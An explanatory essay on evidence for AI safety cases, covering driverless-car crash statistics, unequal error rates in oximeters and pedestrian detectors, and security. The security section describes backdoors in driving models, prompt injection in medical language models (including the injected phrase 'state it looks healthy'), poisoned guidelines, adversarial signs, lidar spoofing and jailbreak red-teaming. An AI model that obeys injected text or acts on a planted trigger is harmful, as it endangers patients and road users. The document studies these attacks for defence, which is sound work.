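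Waymo's 271.3 million miles are barely enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. The distance is close to RAND's number, and at the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles that Scanlon and colleagues cite, 250 million miles without a death would be enough to show a lower rate. But the national rate includes motorways and country roads. On the city streets in the institute's study, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet as deadly as those drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash in the institute's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Over the full 271.3 million miles, it would be expected to have about six. One fatal crash or none over that distance would be good evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers in this respect, but three would not. Waymo's main table combines deaths with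 serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is lower.

Safety in rare situations is even harder to show. If a person were found lying under a stopped car once every 10 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have encountered this about 27 times, and 27 successes would only show that the cars fail in no more than about 10% of such cases. One failure of this kind can matter more than millions of ordinary miles. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her, and Cruise stopped driverless operation the same month.

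Waymo is also adding freeways, which the comparisons exclude, to its service and has begun testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The 271.3 million miles are still relevant to both changes, but how relevant depends on an argument like the one about winter and summer.

### Near misses and other early signs

Crashes and injuries are lagging measures, because they appear only after someone is harmed. Leading measures, such as near misses, hard braking and minor bumps, are meant to give an earlier warning, and they are far more frequent. In 2020, Waymo judged that 6.1 million miles with a safety driver on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in its rate of low-severity collisions. Detecting such differences in the rate of deaths would take many times more miles.

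The share of crashes that are serious among human drivers may not hold for automated cars. Among human drivers in Waymo's data, about 5.7% of injury crashes cause a serious injury or a death. Applying that share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about ten serious ones, but there were three, probably because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes. They have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end ones, and in the institute's data the Waymo car was usually the one struck from behind. The human ratio overstated the danger of Waymo's cars, but it would greatly understate the danger of a car that rarely had minor crashes and sometimes ran red lights at speed.

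Some leading measures of safety are misleading. Disengagements, the moments when a safety driver takes over from the software, used to make headlines in California. Zhao and colleagues argue that reading a falling disengagement rate as a sign of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. A company can lower the rate by telling its drivers to intervene less. Automation bias can also lower it, if drivers who trust the software fail to take over when they should.

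With near misses, somebody has to decide what would have happened otherwise. If a car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers can simulate the encounter without the braking, but Salako and Muhammad note that the answer then depends on the simulation, including its assumptions about how other people would have reacted.

A developer could test whether near misses predict injuries by checking, for each type of crash, whether software versions with fewer near misses later had fewer injuries. This takes a lot of injury data, which near misses were meant to replace. A company with a large fleet can collect that data and then use near misses to judge its next update. A new company would have to assume that the relationship found in another company's cars also holds for its own.

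## Fairness: when an acceptable average hides danger to one group

A large test can pin down a system's average failure rate and still reveal little about a small group of people. SMIRK met its limit on average while missing the construction worker too often, and a medical program can do the same. Suppose a program catches 95% of cases of a disease among 95% of patients, and 70% of cases among the other 5%. Its overall sensitivity is

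(0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.70) = 93.75%,

which meets a requirement of 93%. But it misses 30% of the sick patients in the small group and 5% of those in the large one, a rate six times as high.

The smaller the group, the less an average protects it. Here the program's sensitivity for the small group could fall to 55% before the average dropped below 93%. If the group made up 1% of patients, the program could miss every sick person in it and still average 94%.

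Small groups also produce little data. If the test included 1,000 sick patients, 50 of them would belong to the small group, and the program would have caught 35. The 95% confidence interval around 70% runs from about 56% to 81%. The hospital can be fairly sure that the program does worse for these patients, but it can't tell whether the program misses one in five of them or nearly half. Narrowing the interval to five points on either side would take about 320 sick patients from the group. A hospital that enrolled patients as they arrived would need 6,400 sick patients to find that many, so it makes more sense to recruit extra people from the small group.

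### When a gap is a safety matter

Unequal error is a safety problem when the errors can injure people and the remaining risk to one group exceeds what the safety case allows. Suppose clinicians catch 90% of the program's misses in both groups, leaving final miss rates of 0.5% and 3%. If the hospital can tolerate 1%, only the small group is in danger. A better program might miss 1% of one group and 2% of the other, which leaves 0.1% and 0.2% after the clinicians' checks. The second group still has twice the risk, which may be unfair if the developer could easily have closed the gap. But both groups are within the limit, so the system is safe unless the safety case, like Habli and colleagues', counts risk as acceptable only if it is fairly distributed.

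Unfair hiring and lending programs do not directly injure anyone. Being refused a job or a loan may eventually damage someone's health, but a safety case that had to cover every such effect would have no natural limit. Discrimination law is a better way to address this unfairness.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also considers how AI could lead to injury in its monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) classifies reports of unequal pedestrian detection as an AI hazard because a missed pedestrian could plausibly be hurt, even though the reports described research and no accident.

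### Pulse oximeters and missed low oxygen

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines two wavelengths of light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. It is much simpler than most AI systems, but its errors are easier to study, because a blood sample from an artery gives the right answer. (A sepsis alert that uses oximeter readings as an input may also inherit those errors.)

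Data published in 2020 showed that pulse oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients. Among readings of 92% to 96% from patients receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan's hospital, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the shares were 17.0% and 6.2%. Later research found that patients whose low oxygen the oximeter had missed went on to have worse organ function and die in hospital more often, although they had been about as ill as other patients at the start.

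In HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026), critical care doctor Thomas Valley describes how a false reading can lead to harm. An ambulance crew might leave the patient at home, or an intensive care doctor might withhold steroids from a covid patient who doesn't seem to need oxygen. The usual backup is to look for a bluish colour in the lips or nails, a warning sign of low oxygen, but this may fail for the same people because the colour is harder to see on dark skin.

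The 2020 figures used race as a stand-in for skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone with an instrument in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five models that England's health service had given to covid patients for use at home, on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. For the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. Even this small difference matters, because the health service had told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light-skinned patients and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark-skinned patients, depending on the model.

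A small shift matters this much because many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose a device's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a patient's true level is 92%. The device will show more than 94% about 9% of the time. If it reads one point too high on average, that rises to 25%. Yet the standard accuracy score, the root mean square error, rises only from 1.5 to 1.8, well within the usual limit of 3. Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern by skin tone in this score, even though the miss rates differed greatly.

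The patients in the study were critically ill, and poor circulation can make the devices' errors worse, so the exact rates may not hold for people at home. False alarms were less common among dark-skinned patients, so whether the devices were worse for them depends on which error is more dangerous. For someone deciding whether to call a doctor, missing a real problem is probably more dangerous than a false alarm.

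### The US regulator's response

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but didn't require them to. Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters skin tone bias* reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some companies may have tested on a range of skin tones without saying so in the summary.

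According to FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*, the agency issued a safety warning in 2021, held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and published draft guidance in January 2025. The draft, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends a laboratory study of at least 150 healthy volunteers. At least a quarter should belong to each of three skin-tone groups, and each group should be at least 40% male and at least 40% female. The device should then meet these conditions, with statistical confidence:

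- The root mean square error over all participants is below 3%.
- The average error differs between skin-tone groups by less than 1.5 points when the true oxygen level is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.
- The average error also stays within those limits across a wide range of skin tones measured by instrument.

This is a big improvement on the current international standard, which requires only ten participants and doesn't account for skin tone. But Martin and colleagues point out that 1.5 points is at the upper end of the differences they observed, and those differences came with many more missed cases. They suggest the limit may need to be stricter. A manufacturer could also report how often the device misses low oxygen in each group, which measures the hazard more directly than the average error does.

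The guidance still isn't final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, meaning the FDA will publish it if resources permit. Some manufacturers already claim to do better than the draft recommends. Philips (2026) announced in July that the FDA had cleared a sensor whose accuracy differs by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin when the true level is 85% or higher, but the announcement gives no miss rates.

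### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

King's College London announced in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* that eight pedestrian detectors were almost 20% more accurate for adults than for children, and just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned people than for dark-skinned people. This result was widely reported, but only the age difference remains in the final version of the research, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023). On average, the detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% of dark-skinned ones. Three of the eight had a statistically significant gap by skin tone, and all three missed light-skinned people more often.

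The result for children held up. The eight detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and each did significantly worse for children. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label were children, so including them raises the overall miss rate by 0.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. If so, training on more pictures of children may not close the gap.

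Some differences appeared only in certain conditions. By day, the detectors missed men and women about equally often (17.2% and 17.3%). At night, they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women. They missed 63.2% of children at night, though the main collection of night images contained only 68 children.

These miss rates come from research models tested on single images, so 43.9% does not measure the chance that a driverless car fails to notice a child. The figures show a hazard, and the developer would have to repeat the test on the complete car to find out how much of the difference remains.

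The groups at risk can also be defined by people's situation rather than by who they are. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared how well eight detectors found pedestrians in different poses and with different parts of the body hidden. Hiding the legs reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body, which matters because parked cars can hide pedestrians' legs. Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, so developers don't always have to trade accuracy for fairness.

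### Scans wrongly marked normal

With medical images, the main danger is underdiagnosis, when a program marks a sick patient's scan as normal. Published tests of chest X-ray models have found higher rates of it among women, Black patients and patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes), and even higher rates among patients in more than one of these groups. How much this matters depends on what the hospital does with a "normal" result. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, an error may do no harm. If the program moves "normal" scans to the back of the queue, the patient waits longer, and if it removes them from the queue, it's possible that nobody will look at the scan.

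As with the sepsis model, errors in the reference answers can hide the problem. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in one group, a program that copies their reports will appear accurate for that group. The hospital would need a better reference, such as biopsies or follow-up records, collected in the same way for everyone. If it orders biopsies mainly for patients doctors already suspect are ill, the gap could stay hidden.

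### How to choose the groups

Developers usually start with the categories in their data. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Ninety per cent compared demographic groups, while 19% used socioeconomic factors such as insurance, 14% used clinical ones such as other illnesses, and 5% used features of the hospital or its equipment, such as the make of scanner. The categories can be arbitrary. The review cites a survey of 60 papers that found 14 different ways of classifying race, none of which matched the US census, and another study in which small changes in definition could double the measured disparity.

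In interviews and focus groups, they also asked patients, clinicians and developers who was most likely to be harmed by three AI tools at Stanford's hospitals. Their answers pointed to 11 groups, mostly defined by illness or social circumstances. The developer can then test whether the tools fail these groups, since the answers alone don't prove it.

For a safety case, a good starting point is any characteristic that could change the system's input or the consequences of an error. Skin tone affects how light passes through a finger, and a reflective jacket changes how a person appears on camera. A patient who lives alone has nobody to notice the program's mistake. Characteristics like these deserve a separate test even if no law protects the people who share them.

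Combinations of traits are harder to test because the number of groups multiplies. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so 1,000 sick patients would average 25 in each. Even if the program caught all 25 in one combination, its true miss rate there could be as high as 11%. If a developer compares 40 groups that don't really differ, about two will probably look significantly different by chance.

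Ignoring combinations is still a mistake, since a program could do well for women and for dark-skinned people overall but badly for dark-skinned women. A developer can choose a few combinations in advance, state why, and recruit enough people for each. The FDA's quotas for men and women within each skin-tone group are a modest example, although they would allow as few as 16 dark-skinned women. The developer can also scan the remaining combinations for warning signs and collect more data wherever one appears.

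### Fairness hazard analysis

In *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues adapt a method from safety engineering to trace how errors arise and spread, which error rates by group don't show. Analysts first diagram the whole process, including the people in it. They then check each person and program against a list of eight common causes of unfairness, such as unrepresentative training data or a recruiter's stereotypes. For each hazard, they rate its impact and likelihood and note which later steps it could affect. Finally, they change the process to prevent, detect or compensate for the unfairness, and repeat the analysis on the new version.

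Broccia and colleagues apply the method to hiring. One program extracts information from CVs, a second program ranks the candidates, and a recruiter chooses whom to interview. One hazard is that the first program treats maternity leave as missing experience. This lowers the candidate's rank, and a recruiter who trusts the ranking never sees her. The proposed remedies include telling the ranking program to disregard past imbalances, which may not work, and adding a second recruiter who reviews the list independently.

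The method is easy to apply to physical harm. In the sepsis example, the analysts might start with an oximeter that reads too high on dark skin. The alert program then calculates too low a risk score, the nurse sees no alert, and the patient gets antibiotics late. The hospital could test the program separately by skin tone and tell nurses to watch for falling oxygen levels instead of relying on one reading.

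One of the method's rules would be dangerous in a safety case. If the organisation intends a difference in treatment, or considers it justified, the analysts record it but rate its impact as "none". Broccia and colleagues give this rating to a preference for graduates of prestigious universities. An employer may be entitled to that preference, but a car company can't remove the risk to children by deciding that its detector's bias towards adults is intentional. The analysts should rate the harm first and discuss the justification separately.

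The evidence that the method works is thin. Three of the researchers carried out the hiring analysis themselves, and twelve academics discussed the method in two focus groups. The academics generally liked it but found the ratings of impact and likelihood subjective.

### Equal by one measure, unequal by another

Even with perfect data, a developer can't make a system fair by every common measure. Take two groups of 1,000 patients in which sepsis is four times as common in one as in the other. An alert with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate in both groups would perform like this:

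| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 40 |
| False alerts | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 30% |

The error rates are equal, but an alert means much less for a patient in group B. To bring the share of correct alerts in group B up to 67% at the same sensitivity, the developer would have to cut the false alerts there from 95 to 20. Group B's false positive rate would then be 2.1%, against 10% in group A. In general, if *b* is the share of a group with the disease and *v* is the share of its alerts that are correct,

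false positive rate = sensitivity × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*.

If *b* differs between two groups but sensitivity and *v* are the same, the false positive rates must differ, unless the alerts are never wrong or never catch anyone.

Another common measure, statistical parity, asks for the same share of alerts in each group. Here that would mean withholding alerts from sick patients in group A or adding false ones in group B. (For pedestrian detection, as Li and colleagues note, parity and equal sensitivity come to the same thing, because everyone in the comparison really is a pedestrian.)

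A safety case can avoid much of this conflict by starting from the hazard. If the hazard is untreated sepsis, the false negative rate in each group matters most. If false alerts lead to risky treatment, the case needs a limit on those as well. Other measures may still matter for fairness, but poor results on them don't make the system unsafe.

Making a program equally sensitive for every group can also make it less safe. The program at the start of this section misses about 63 of 1,000 sick patients. A developer could close the gap by reducing its sensitivity to 70% for everyone, but that would raise the number of misses to 300 without helping any patient in the small group. This seems indefensible on safety grounds when an alert for one patient doesn't take care away from another. The case is less clear if the hospital has too few intensive care beds, because a flagged patient may then take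 the bed of someone the program missed.

### A floor, a limit on the gap, or no group worse off

A safety requirement about groups can take several forms. A worst-group floor sets a minimum level of performance that every group must receive. A limit on the gap restricts the difference between groups, and a no-worse-off rule forbids a new system to increase any group's risk compared with whatever it replaces. Li and colleagues' results show how differently these rules can treat the same detectors:

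| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |

A gap limit of 15 points would accept CSP and reject the other two, although CSP misses nearly twice as many children. The choice of arithmetic matters too. Measured as a ratio, CSP's disparity is 1.3 and Faster R-CNN's is 5, but a child is still much better off with Faster R-CNN. A floor that allowed a detector to miss at most 30% of any group would reject CSP and accept the others. (Real limits would have to come from the tolerable number of collisions, as in the braking example.)

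The no-worse-off rule would let a company replace CSP with Faster R-CNN, because both groups benefit even though the gap between them grows. Read strictly, it would forbid replacing Faster R-CNN with Cascade R-CNN, which misses 0.5 percentage points more children. That is about three children out of 591 and could easily be chance, so the rule needs a margin for uncertainty. The rule also depends on the old system being safe for children, because a new system can satisfy it and be just as dangerous as the old one.

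A floor is the best main requirement because it limits the risk each person faces, but it takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a program catches at least 90% of cases in a group, a developer needs to test it on 29 sick patients from that group with no misses. A program that really catches 95% of cases would pass this test less than a quarter of the time, so the test should be considerably larger and allow a few misses.

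The other rules are useful alongside it. A company can apply the no-worse-off rule to every software update, so that improving results for most people doesn't worsen them for a few. A large gap is a good reason to look for a cause, even when every group is above the floor. The FDA's draft sets an overall accuracy limit and limits on the gap, but no separate floor for each group. Britain's draft principle against disproportionate risk to any group of road users would also need some measurable rule before an engineer could test a car against it.

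Some groups, such as people with a rare disease, will be too small for a developer to judge how well the program works for them. The developer can exclude them from the approved use, which protects them from the program's mistakes but also denies them its benefits. Or it can let clinicians use the program as a second opinion for these patients, with the usual tests still in place, and record the results until there are enough to judge.

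## Security: why average performance says little about an attacker

An average error rate describes inputs that arrive in their usual proportions, but an attacker looks for the inputs that fail and sends only those. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that might happen by accident one time in a million may happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. A safety claim based on ordinary inputs therefore no longer holds once an attacker can choose the inputs. For example, three thousand failure-free trials with ordinary pedestrians don't show how the system will respond to a person whose jacket carries a pattern designed to fool its camera. Recruiting more patients from a small group for a test can protect that group because it will make up a fairly stable share of future patients, but this approach doesn't work for attackers, who can change how often a failing input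 appears.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an extreme example. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data and later sets off with a trigger. In this case the trigger was graffiti combined with text, and the attack worked 87% of the time on one driving model and 90% on another. Without the trigger, the models misbehaved in 0.19% and 0% of cases, so a tester who ran 1,000 ordinary scenes would see about two odd results from the first model and none from the second.

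Qi and colleagues point out that a safeguard may still prevent many accidents even if attackers can get around it, so dismissing it would be a mistake. A developer should report its performance with and without an attacker separately.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

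An attack that works 1% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to lower the attack's success rate to about 1 in 3,900. A script may make 200 attempts on a chatbot in a few minutes, and 200 cars driving past a misleading road sign also amount to 200 attempts.

The 87% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts rarely are. Suppose the 1% comes from a test of many systems, and the attack always succeeds on one in a hundred of them and never on the rest. Then 200 attempts on one system have only a 1% chance of success. But attackers also learn from their failures, and once somebody publishes a method that works, everyone else's first attempt may succeed. The true probability could therefore be well above or below 87%.

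### Security-informed safety

*Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) proposed reviewing an existing safety case by asking whether someone could deliberately make each claim false. The hazards stay the same, but their likelihood may change because someone may want to cause them.

Their example is an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. The table applies their main points to the pump.

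| Original claim | What the safety case has to add |
|---|---|
| The pump delivers its service safely | Who might attack it and with what resources, and whether it leaks information that would help them |
| Staff have configured it correctly | Limits on who can change the settings, and independent checks of changes |
| The pump on the ward is equivalent to the one the evaluators tested | Evidence that nobody tampered with it in the supply chain |
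| Engineers have dealt with its vulnerabilities | The possibility that a development tool inserts malicious code or conceals a finding |
| It will remain safe in future | A plan for attackers who improve while the defences age, which may shorten the pump's working life |

The claim about the supply chain is worded as before but needs different evidence. Sampling one pump in 50 is a reasonable way to find manufacturing faults, but it would probably miss a single pump that someone had altered.

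Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that attacks can undermine the independence of safety barriers. In the two-hospital example, clinicians caught some of the cases the program missed. An intruder who changes a patient's test results could defeat both barriers at once, because the program and the clinician would rely on the same false results.

An attack may not involve the AI model. Guidance from the University of York describes how someone could send false data to the software that sets a driverless vehicle's speed, making the vehicle crash into an obstacle that its sensors had correctly detected. The attacker could also trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

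The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has adopted the slogan, and its *Security-informed safety* calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it doesn't consider security. The method separates issues that concern only security from those that also affect safety. This distinction is more precise than the slogan, which is too strong if taken literally because some security failures endanger nobody. Even where a regulator leaves cyber resilience to other rules, the safety case has to identify the attacks that could cause the hazards it covers. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) says there is little advice on how to combine safety and security arguments, and offers a framework for doing so.

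### When security measures cause harm

Security controls can conflict with the need to keep a safety system available, as Bloomfield and colleagues note. Suppose a hospital pump locks after three wrong passwords. This makes it harder for an intruder to guess the password, but it also locks out a nurse who mistypes it three times during a cardiac arrest. An emergency override would let the nurse in, and possibly the intruder as well, so the hospital might have the override sound an alarm at the nurses' station.

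Patches involve a similar trade-off. Installing one immediately puts untested software on a machine that keeps patients alive, while testing it first leaves the security hole open in the meantime. Suppose a known hole has a 1% chance per week of leading to a harmful attack, and an untested patch has a 0.5% chance of introducing an equally harmful fault. Even a test that finds every fault is worth the delay only if it takes less than half a week.

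AI safeguards can also block legitimate work. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) had to leave Gemini 1.5 out of the main experiment in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* because the model's safeguards prevented its use on radiology images.

### What security tests measure

| Measure | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack (the share of answers that stay correct when someone alters the inputs) | A claim about specified attacks of a specified strength | A better attack lowers it |
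| Attack success rate | An estimate of harm, if the number of attempts is known | The average can hide one very weak target |
| Effort needed to break a safeguard, in hours or money | A claim that attackers with limited resources will give up | It can collapse when someone publishes a method |
| Time to detect and repair a breach | A claim that attackers will have only a short opportunity | It is no help if the harm comes sooner |

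Testers can prove that a system has a weakness by attacking it successfully, but if they fail, they have shown only that they didn't find one in the time they had. A safety case should therefore state who the testers were, what they knew about the system and how long they tried.

Evaluators also have to define what counts as a successful attack. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) simulates traffic in which cars exchange messages and an attacker sends false ones. In one run, a false speed report made a car accelerate from near standstill and hit the stationary sender at about 24 km/h. But the total number of collisions doesn't show which cars acted on false information, and the paper warns that a lower total is not evidence of better safety. It therefore traces each collision back to the car's movement, then to the command that caused that movement, and finally to the original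 message.

### Attacks on medical models

Models with high exam scores can still fail often under attack. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) took questions that language models had answered correctly and used attack software to rework them for up to five rounds. The models' median score on the original exam was above 80%, but a median of 94% of their correct answers became wrong. Even o4-mini, the most robust model, failed on 69% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. A model that scored 80% and then lost 94% of its correct answers would be about 5% accurate under attack.

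The 94% counts a question as failed if the attack succeeded in any round. If the rounds were independent, a 43% success rate per round would produce that figure. Few patients would rephrase a question five times to mislead a model, so the figure describes failures under a persistent attacker and shouldn't be read as an error rate for ordinary use. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* also found that the models best at diagnosis were still substantially vulnerable to attack.

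Prompt injection is a more direct threat. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of security in health systems, defines it as an attack in which someone supplies text that a language model treats as instructions when it should treat it as data. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 dialogues (94%) with injected instructions, compared with 4 of 108 without them.

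Larger models did little better in a follow-up experiment with a pregnant patient. Under attack, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None recommended it without the attack. Five successful attacks out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, which would still be intolerable.

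These percentages apply when an attacker can already intercept messages between the patient and the model, for instance through a malicious browser extension. To estimate the risk to patients, a safety case would also need data on how often that happens, which Lee and colleagues didn't measure.

Attackers can also tamper with the documents that a model consults. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to choose between a real clinical guideline and an altered copy. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. They did worse than random choice when the change removed a warning or allergy information, contradicted a safety restriction or altered a dose, choosing the altered copy 54% to 62% of the time.

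The order of the documents mattered even more. The models picked the altered guideline 63% of the time when it came first and 18% when it came second. The overall figure of 40.6% averages over random orders, but an attacker who can push a document to the top of the search results would succeed 63% of the time.

Adding a second model as a check may not help, because it can have the same weakness as the first. Clusmann and colleagues placed instructions such as "state it looks healthy" in or alongside images of cancer, and GPT-4o's rate of missed lesions rose from 22% to 89%. They had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and correct the first answer. This failed to protect three of the four models. For the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a prompt demanding ethical behaviour reduced successful attacks from 65% to 28%. All four models are now old and the study used only 18 images,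 so the exact rates matter less than the failure of the second check.

### Attacks on vehicles

Attacks that work on a recognition model often fail on the complete car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published methods of hiding stop signs and speed limit signs from four commercial car models. The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and method. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

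A likely reason is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it, so an attacker has to hide the sign in every image. If a sticker hides it in 90% of images and the car takes 20 independent images, the sign stays hidden only 12% of the time. Repetition helps an attacker who uses a fake sign instead, because a fake that the car detects in just 10% of images has an 88% chance of being detected at least once in 20.

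However, the two combinations that worked did so every time. An attacker who knew about them would choose those cars and signs, and the 6.7% average would be no comfort to the owners. (Wang and colleagues don't say which brands they tested.)

Other attacks target the sensors. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used lasers to hide objects from a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. They succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. Cameras are vulnerable too. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle.

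Cars that share sensor data can also receive false data. In the simulations of *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), an attack made a car brake unnecessarily on 9 of 12 clear roads, cutting its speed by about half within a second. Another attack delayed necessary braking in 4 of 10 cases. The paper's defence detected the attack in all 22 runs. For ordinary faults, that result would support a detection rate of at least 87%. Here it supports that rate only for the attacks tested, because an attacker who learns how the defence works will try something else.

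Driving models that can read can be attacked much more cheaply, with a printed sign. *CHAI* (2025) describes signs with wording and colours that researchers optimised to influence such models. One system chose to turn left when shown a sign with that instruction, even though pedestrians were crossing and it had recognised them. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives the attack a success rate of 81.8% against this system, a research model called DriveLM. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, notes that the tests used simulations and a miniature car, and that existing driverless vehicles aren't necessarily at risk.

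These results are hard to combine into one estimate for a real fleet. *SoK* (2026), a survey that classifies 20 ways of attacking a vehicle's perception, found that nobody had yet evaluated such attacks comprehensively in changing real-world conditions.

### From attacker effort to expected harm

For general-purpose models, the main worry is often that users will get help with something dangerous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every question. The developer trains it to refuse, filters its inputs and outputs, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours. The safety case's top-level claim is that the assistant doesn't raise expected harm above some threshold.

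The evidence comes from four steps:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A red team, which the developer pays to break the safeguards, tries to get useful answers. The developer records how long each member takes.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds this time.
4. An "uplift model" converts the extra time into expected harm.

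The model calculates the expected harm per year as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards affect only *p*(*t*). If a novice needs 30 days to make some number of requests and another 60 to get past the safeguards, the chance of success that would have come after 30 days comes after 90. Some people will have given up by then. The harm due to the assistant is *R* with the assistant minus *R* without it.

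Suppose, for example, that 20 people a year make an attempt. Fifteen give up after one month and five continue for six months. The safeguards triple the time everything takes, so the five who continue achieve in six months what they could have done in two without the safeguards.

| | Chance of success after one month | Chance of success after six months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
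| No assistant | 0% | 0.2% | 0.010 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 0.115 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 0.4% | 0.020 |

If a successful attempt would kill 1,000 people on average, the unprotected assistant adds 105 expected deaths a year and the protected one adds 10. A developer with a threshold of 20 expected deaths a year could release the protected version. But if there were 60 attempts a year instead of 20, the protected version would add 30 expected deaths and exceed the threshold. No red team can measure the number of attempts, so the decision may depend on an expert's guess.

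### Do the assumptions hold?

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false, but that a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic values. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This is doubtful, because an assistant that makes a difficult project look feasible could also attract people who would never have started. Another is that novices don't benefit from more than a fixed number of requests per day, which suits a chatbot better than an AI agent.

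The safety case also relies on red-team members being more skilled, on average, than individual novices. Even if they are, a large group of novices may be more likely to find a jailbreak. Suppose ten red-team members each have a 5% chance per month of finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks every answer. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 40%. If 2,000 users each have a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. Clymer and colleagues recognise that the pool of attackers grows after release, so their red team keeps working, searches the internet and buys jailbreaks on black markets. It could still miss a method that its discoverer keeps private.

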